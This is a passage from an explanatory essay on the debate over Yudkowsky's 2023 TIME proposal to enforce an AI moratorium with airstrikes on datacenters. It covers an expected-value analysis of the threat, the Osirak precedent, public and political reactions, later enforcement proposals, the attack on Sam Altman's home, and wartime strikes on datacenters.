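With the other numbers held fixed, the dispute is only about *q* and *c*. Someone who is nearly sure of extinction, as Yudkowsky is, should favour the threat even if it almost never works, while someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten should favour it only if it works at least 47% of the time. titotal called the chance that any individual cluster would cause the apocalypse "miniscule". If that chance were one in a thousand, the threat would have to work more than 99% of the time to be worth making, but titotal's post put the chance of compliance below 1%.

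On these numbers, the strike is worth carrying out for its own sake only if *q* is above 0.4. Below that, the allies would be threatening something they would regret doing, and a government that knew this would have good reason to defy the threat.

The calculation supports Yudkowsky's point about clarity. For allies who are going to strike anyway, announcing the strike first adds *c* × (*q*(1 − *e*) + *rk*), which is never negative. Even if the datacenter is harmless and *q* is zero, the announcement still adds *crk*, because it sometimes prevents a pointless war. So Yudkowsky can be right that a strike with a warning is better than one without, even if titotal is right that most people should want neither.

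A strike is harder to justify in his Russia example, because there he made retaliation certain. With *r* = 1, the expected loss is 0.6 and the strike can gain at most 0.3, so it isn't worth it even if extinction is otherwise certain. Even if the strike were sure to end the danger, *q* would have to be above 0.6, well above the "some risk" he supposed the allies believed in. He could reply that *k* should be much smaller, since survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild and have descendants. If *k* is 0.1 and the other numbers are those in the table, a strike is just worth it at *q* = 0.1. People who agree about AI can therefore still disagree about the policy because they value the distant future differently.

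The calculation compares the threat with doing nothing, although the real alternative includes sanctions and chip controls. It omits the chance that the threat makes a country hurry or hide its work, the deaths in a war that stays conventional, and the encouragement the threat gives other governments to issue their own ultimatums. It also assumes that a failed strike does not increase the danger, but the history of the precedent Yudkowsky chose gives some reason to doubt that.

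### Osirak

Yudkowsky cited Israel's attack on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent for striking a non-signatory. He wrote that without the attack Iraq "might well have possessed nuclear weapons" when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes. At least ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died, according to The Independent's *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

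Legality aside, Israel's attack on Iraq is a poor example of enforcement against an outsider, because Iraq belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel had never joined. In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the UN Security Council condemned the attack and noted that Iraq had been a member since 1970 and had accepted inspection of all its nuclear activities. The Council called on Israel to open its own nuclear sites to inspectors and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. Even the United States voted in favour, according to the Council's voting record.

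Osirak is also evidence about a strike rather than an announced threat. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, declared only after the attack that Israel would not let its enemies develop weapons of mass destruction, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025). Earlier attacks had served as warnings, but Iraq kept building after Israeli agents damaged the reactor cores in France in 1979 and Iranian aircraft raided the site in 1980.

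Whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb has long been disputed. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), concluded that it did not substantially delay one. Osirak was badly suited to making plutonium. The Iraqis expected it to produce about two kilograms a year and the CIA expected about one, but even a very sophisticated bomb needs five. To divert enough for a single weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods some 1,200 times in front of French technicians, whose government could cut off the fuel.

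After the strike on Osirak, Saddam Hussein brought a leading physicist back from detention and told him to build a bomb in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists to 7,000, and from $400 million to $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while work on the bomb went on elsewhere.

The best argument for Israel's strike on the reactor, which Reiter credits to Jeremy Tamsett, is that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult to finish by 1991. Reiter replied that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway, and that Iraq still had unsolved problems with the bomb's design. He thought Iraq would probably not have had a nuclear weapon by 1991 even without the strike, the opposite of what Yudkowsky supposed.

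Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used newer Iraqi sources and found that the strike had mixed effects. It pushed Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route, but it also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Reiter, relying on an Iraqi scientist whose honesty others dispute, had dated Saddam's order to build a bomb to 1979. The two accounts therefore differ about what Iraq was doing before the attack, but they agree that it tried much harder afterwards. On Braut-Hegghammer's account, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon a decade later, when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work.

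How far this carries over to AI depends on how easily a country could replace what it lost. In a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggested that a country with only a rudimentary programme may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find suppliers, while an advanced one may rebuild quickly and with more determination. A non-signatory that had smuggled in its chips would resemble the country with a rudimentary programme, especially if the allies were tracking every GPU, while a country with its own chip industry would resemble the advanced one. Yudkowsky also needed the moratorium to hold for decades, so the allies might have to bomb the same country repeatedly, which Braut-Hegghammer doubted would be a lasting solution.

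Datacenters are easy enough to hit. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates. Murphy (2026), in *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, calls this the first deliberate wartime attack on commercial datacenters by any country. But Iran was already at war, and the Emirates have no nuclear weapons. Iraq had none either when Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, so that strike offers some evidence about whether an attack ends a danger but none about whether a nuclear power would retaliate.

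The Cuban missile crisis is closer to the Russia example. In September 1962 John F. Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, but it was already doing so secretly and carried on. Several of his advisers then urged airstrikes on the missile sites. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and a secret deal to remove American missiles from Turkey, in large part because he feared that bombing would lead to nuclear war. Yudkowsky could answer that Kennedy did not think the missiles would kill everyone if he left them there. Yudkowsky's second premise requires leaders who believe a datacenter would kill everyone if left alone, and who are sure enough of it to bomb the datacenter despite the risk of nuclear war.

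## What the episode changed in the debate over pausing AI

In March 2023 no government was close to believing that a datacenter might kill everyone, but a reporter raised Yudkowsky's essay at the White House press briefing on 30 March, the day after TIME published it. According to the White House transcript, the reporter first asked whether the administration would regulate AI, now that a thousand of "the world's smartest people" were warning of profound risks. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, took him to mean the Future of Life Institute's open letter and pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles that the administration had published in October 2022.

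The reporter then told Jean-Pierre that an expert from MIRI was predicting that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause, and asked whether she would agree that this "does not sound good". People in the room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. He tried again: "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She replied that there was "a comprehensive process in place", and she used the words "comprehensive process" at least five times in the exchange.

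A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which politicians and journalists make light of a comet about to destroy the Earth. That seems a little unfair, since the reporter had told a joke and people laughed. He quoted only the essay's prediction of extinction. Neither he nor Jean-Pierre mentioned airstrikes or nuclear war, and Yudkowsky had yet to publish most of his clarifications. The exchange shows that Yudkowsky's prediction reached the White House within a day and that the administration had nothing new to announce. It isn't evidence of what officials thought of the enforcement he wanted.

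### Whether the frankness helped

People who already worried about AI argued over whether Yudkowsky should have written the two disputed sentences. One blogger who shared most of his fears would have kept the call for an international ban but cut both sentences, accepting a less stark essay, because they gave hostile readers good material to use against him. The same blogger saw gains from the candour, including the question at the White House, and admitted that it is hard to tell which blunt statements win attention and which only do damage. The White House question probably did not depend on the disputed sentences, since the reporter quoted the prediction of extinction, which would have been in the essay either way.

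The economist Tyler Cowen took Yudkowsky's directness as a sign that he was not so intelligent, and suggested that people should rethink what intelligence is good for. A blogger replied that if high intelligence implies hiding one's real beliefs, Cowen should consider what this means for highly intelligent AI.

jacquesthibs, who posted excerpts from Yudkowsky's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, expected the essay to alienate people. He thought the proposal would fail and its backers would then find it harder to work with anyone who cared about safety but still wanted to use AI. Brian Tomasik, another commenter, thought the essay would hurt a strategy of staying friendly with AI companies while speeding up safety research, but that alarming the public would help a strategy of having governments slow the companies down, even if it angered AI developers. He did see a risk of crying wolf,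 because it could be harder to raise the alarm again if a few years passed without a disaster.

A day later jacquesthibs was less sure. The reaction had been much bigger than he expected, and he began to see a path to far more investment in safety, partly because Jeff Bezos had just followed Yudkowsky on Twitter. (Following an account commits nobody to anything.)

The forum member lilly tried to find out how outsiders would react, and sent the essay to four friends who had no connection with AI, effective altruism or the San Francisco Bay Area:

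- One could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but deferred to the experts and wanted development slowed drastically.
- Another wanted safeguards but found the essay overwrought. This friend thought Yudkowsky had not shown why an AI would want people's atoms, and compared the argument to Descartes' attempt to prove God's existence from the idea of God.
- A third felt as unqualified to disagree as an anti-vaxxer arguing with a virologist, and thought slowing down was obviously right.
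- The last found the tone a little over the top and still expected AI to improve the world, but agreed that there should be more safeguards.

In lilly's summary, none of the four brought up airstrikes or nuclear war. They all wanted more caution, but they supported something closer to the open letter than to an indefinite ban. lilly had picked them for being smart and reasonable and did not claim that they represented TIME's readers. Four friends are too few to settle much, but their responses count against the idea that an ordinary reader would notice only the two sentences.

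A poll from about that time found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end human life. Without a comparable figure from before Yudkowsky's essay, nobody can say how much of that concern he caused.

### How opponents used the airstrike sentence

One forum member predicted that the essay would do little harm to anyone but its author. The member expected the public to stop treating people concerned about AI as one group, because so many well-known people were now voicing concern, from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

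Ten weeks after Yudkowsky's TIME essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen treated people worried about AI risk as one group. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that the "true believers" in AI risk, some of whom had helped to invent the technology, were arguing for restrictions ranging from a ban on AI development to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". He linked to the TIME essay there but did not name Yudkowsky. A reader would think that the believers in general wanted airstrikes and nuclear war, though even Yudkowsky had described nuclear war only as a risk worth running.

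The literary scholar Alan Jacobs objected to this in marginal notes on Andreessen's essay. He found Yudkowsky "pretty weird" and about as extreme as critics of AI get, but complained that Andreessen presented this extremity as the critics' shared position. The record supports Jacobs. A week before Andreessen published, Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for airstrikes or any other policy.

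Yudkowsky's airstrike sentence gave Andreessen a reason to discuss the believers in AI risk instead of their case. He wrote that because their position was so extreme and "already calling for physical violence", he would question their motives, which he normally avoided doing. He then suggested that some wanted credit for building something momentous, that others made a living from predicting doom, and that the movement resembled a cult. He would presumably have opposed a pause anyway, since he also made arguments unrelated to Yudkowsky, chiefly that AI is not alive and has no goals, and that nobody had offered a testable hypothesis of how it would kill people.

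Yudkowsky was still complaining about misquotation three years later in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where he accused some opponents of fabricating quotations in which he called for "bombing" or "nuking" datacenters. His complaint about "bombing" is rather weak, since destroying a building by airstrike is bombing it. But saying only that he called for bombing datacenters leaves out the agreement between states and the condition that someone has defied it.

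Yudkowsky has a better case on nuclear weapons, but not a perfect one. A reader commenting on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* quoted a podcast interview from before the TIME essay, in which he had wondered how the world might get to a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons to enforce the ban. Another commenter supplied his later response, in which he said that he had forgotten the remark, had been speaking off the cuff about a world that had already survived, and did not endorse it as a goal. He withdrew the phrasing and apologised. So at least some people who remembered him talking about a nuclear strike were remembering something he had said, though not in TIME.

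### Force in later proposals

MIRI had worked mainly on the technical problem of making AI safe, but it shifted towards policy. Yudkowsky used to tell people who hoped for regulation to get dangerous pathogen research banned first, as an easier test. In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive wrote that policy work offered "a glimmer of hope". A LessWrong reviewer later called the TIME essay an important milestone in this shift. Yudkowsky replied that he was still not very optimistic about policy, but "there is just nothing else left." By his account, he turned to governments because he had lost hope in the research, so the essay was more a sign of MIRI's change than its cause.

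Three texts from 2025 dealt with enforcement by force in more detail than he had in 2023.

| Proposal | Who may use force | Against whom | After what steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIME essay, 2023 | Allied governments | A non-signatory building a GPU cluster | None stated |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, March 2025 | Any state that feels threatened | A rival close to dominance through AI | Spying, then covert sabotage and cyberattacks |
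| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | The powers behind a treaty | A country building an unmonitored datacenter | An explanation, a request to stop and a warning |
| MIRI's draft agreement, November 2025 | Any member | Anyone, member or not, on credible evidence | Sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency |

*Superintelligence Strategy* is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that any great power would act to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate it or escape control, and that each could sabotage the other's project. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They advised states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build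 datacenters away from cities.

They agree with Yudkowsky on clarity but on little else. They did not want a moratorium, and doubted that one would hold without a means of verifying it. Under their scheme, a state could attack out of fear of a rival, without a treaty. The threat of attack is supposed to keep AI projects below a dangerous level while competition continues, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the competition to end.

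Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They imagined the great powers telling a country outside the treaty that its datacenter terrified them, asking it to stop, and warning that they would otherwise destroy the building. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quoted their proposed means as "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes". The TIME essay had not specified that the airstrikes would be conventional, and the book lists them after two quieter methods. Yudkowsky and Soares still accepted the risk of nuclear war, arguing that "data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons".

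They also gave a figure for the limit on computing power, which the essay had not done, proposing that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Reason reported that they thought their measures "wouldn't make much of a difference with regard to state power". That is hard to believe, because enforcing the limit would require an authority to find every set of nine chips in the world.

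The book became a bestseller. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Congressman Brad Sherman had held up the book in the chambers of Congress. But according to The Decoder, Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down, and that anything less was "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

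MIRI's draft agreement is the closest thing to a legal text for what Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he summed it up as collecting the expensive chips used to train and run large AIs in a limited number of datacenters, under international supervision. The draft, intended for a coalition led by the United States and China, sets the threshold for supervision at the equivalent of 16 H100s, the leading Nvidia chip of 2023. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4. If a member has credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence, it may sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware, but force must be proportionate and a last resort.

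The draft covers cheating by a member, which Yudkowsky had not discussed. Members acknowledge in advance that others may act against them, which gives an attack on a member a stronger legal basis. The draft relies on the right of self-defence for attacks on non-signatories, so the legal case for bombing them is still weak.

By September 2026 a Washington think tank was also discussing strikes, but as a way to stop China from reaching AGI first. In the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes wanted American agencies to work out what intelligence they would need before attacking the datacenters where China trains and runs AGI, a question Yudkowsky had left open. Stokes, the official in the headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. In a Chinese news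 item, 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), a Shanghai AI researcher attributed the talk of attack to American anxiety.

Not all of this came from Yudkowsky. MIRI's draft and the book clearly derive from his essay, but Hendrycks and his co-authors modelled their scheme on nuclear deterrence, and Stokes also drew a comparison with the Cold War. Yudkowsky has claimed only one effect on legislation, which is more modest and unrelated to airstrikes. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he recalled telling the backers of a proposed national ban on new datacenters that an AI could kill people just as easily from another country. They later added a restriction on exporting GPUs. He wrote that he was amazed that his words "plausibly had any effect whatsoever".

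### The attack on Sam Altman's house

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and that he pleaded not guilty. Officers found a manifesto that advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors. At a July hearing the court set a date for the preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about the defendant's mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

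There were other threats that spring. Five days after the attack, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby uninvited, told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed", and said he had come to warn someone. Ellis and colleagues attributed the surge in threats to growing opposition to AI in general.

Some people blamed those who warn about extinction and called criticism of AI "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes it likely that some unknown listener will turn violent. Others had claimed the airstrike sentence was disguised incitement. Yudkowsky replied in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a movement's leaders owe the public a plea for good behaviour, which he and others had made, but cannot guarantee that everyone will heed it. He did not think a society should let "the whim of any madman" decide what people may say about a danger to everybody.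 He also accused some supporters of faster AI development of taunting worried people in the hope that one would snap. He wished Altman "no fear of violence" beyond the law that binds everyone, "nor fire in the night".

The attack looks like what Mike Solana had predicted in 2023, although nobody died. The reasoning behind it, as far as one can reconstruct it, was not Yudkowsky's. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* quoted the criminal complaint, in which the accused wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he must "lead by example" and show that he was sincere. That is close to Solana's argument that people who really believed in extinction would be planting bombs. The same commenter had heard that two activist groups, Stop AI and PauseAI, had rejected the man's open interest in violence. Years of warnings about extinction, including Yudkowsky's, may still have helped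 to give him the idea.

Yudkowsky also argued that violence makes a movement lose public sympathy. The evidence for this is weaker than he made it sound. Another commenter cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news articles about protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. In those experiments, violent protesters mostly missed out on the support that peaceful protest would have won. A third commenter doubted even this finding, since few researchers would want to publish a paper showing that violence works.

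### Datacenters in wartime

Airstrikes on datacenters sounded outlandish to many readers in 2023, but by the end of 2026 they had become an ordinary part of war. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones took out three datacenters belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian datacenters, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, grouped these attacks with those in the Gulf as a new front in war. The strategist Phillips O'Brien expected armies to regard datacenters as legitimate targets from then on, and expected attacks on them even in conflicts short of war (O'Brien (2026), *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*).

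The Yandex strikes are relevant to Yudkowsky's Russia example because a country hit Russian datacenters and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But they are only slight evidence that his policy would be safe. Russia and Ukraine had been at war for more than four years and had long been bombing each other's infrastructure, so the strikes changed little, whereas allies at peace with Russia would be starting a war.

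Nobody carried out these strikes to prevent extinction. When Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, threatened AI datacenters in an interview broadcast on 30 November, he said that if the United States restarted the war, the American capital market would collapse and every family's investments would suffer. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) described Americans replying with the addresses of datacenters near their homes. They were joking, but the dislike was real, and in November voters had backed 40 of 41 local ballot measures to restrict AI datacenters. Landymore traced the hostility mainly to how fast companies were building in people's neighbourhoods, a grievance that owes little to Yudkowsky's TIME article.
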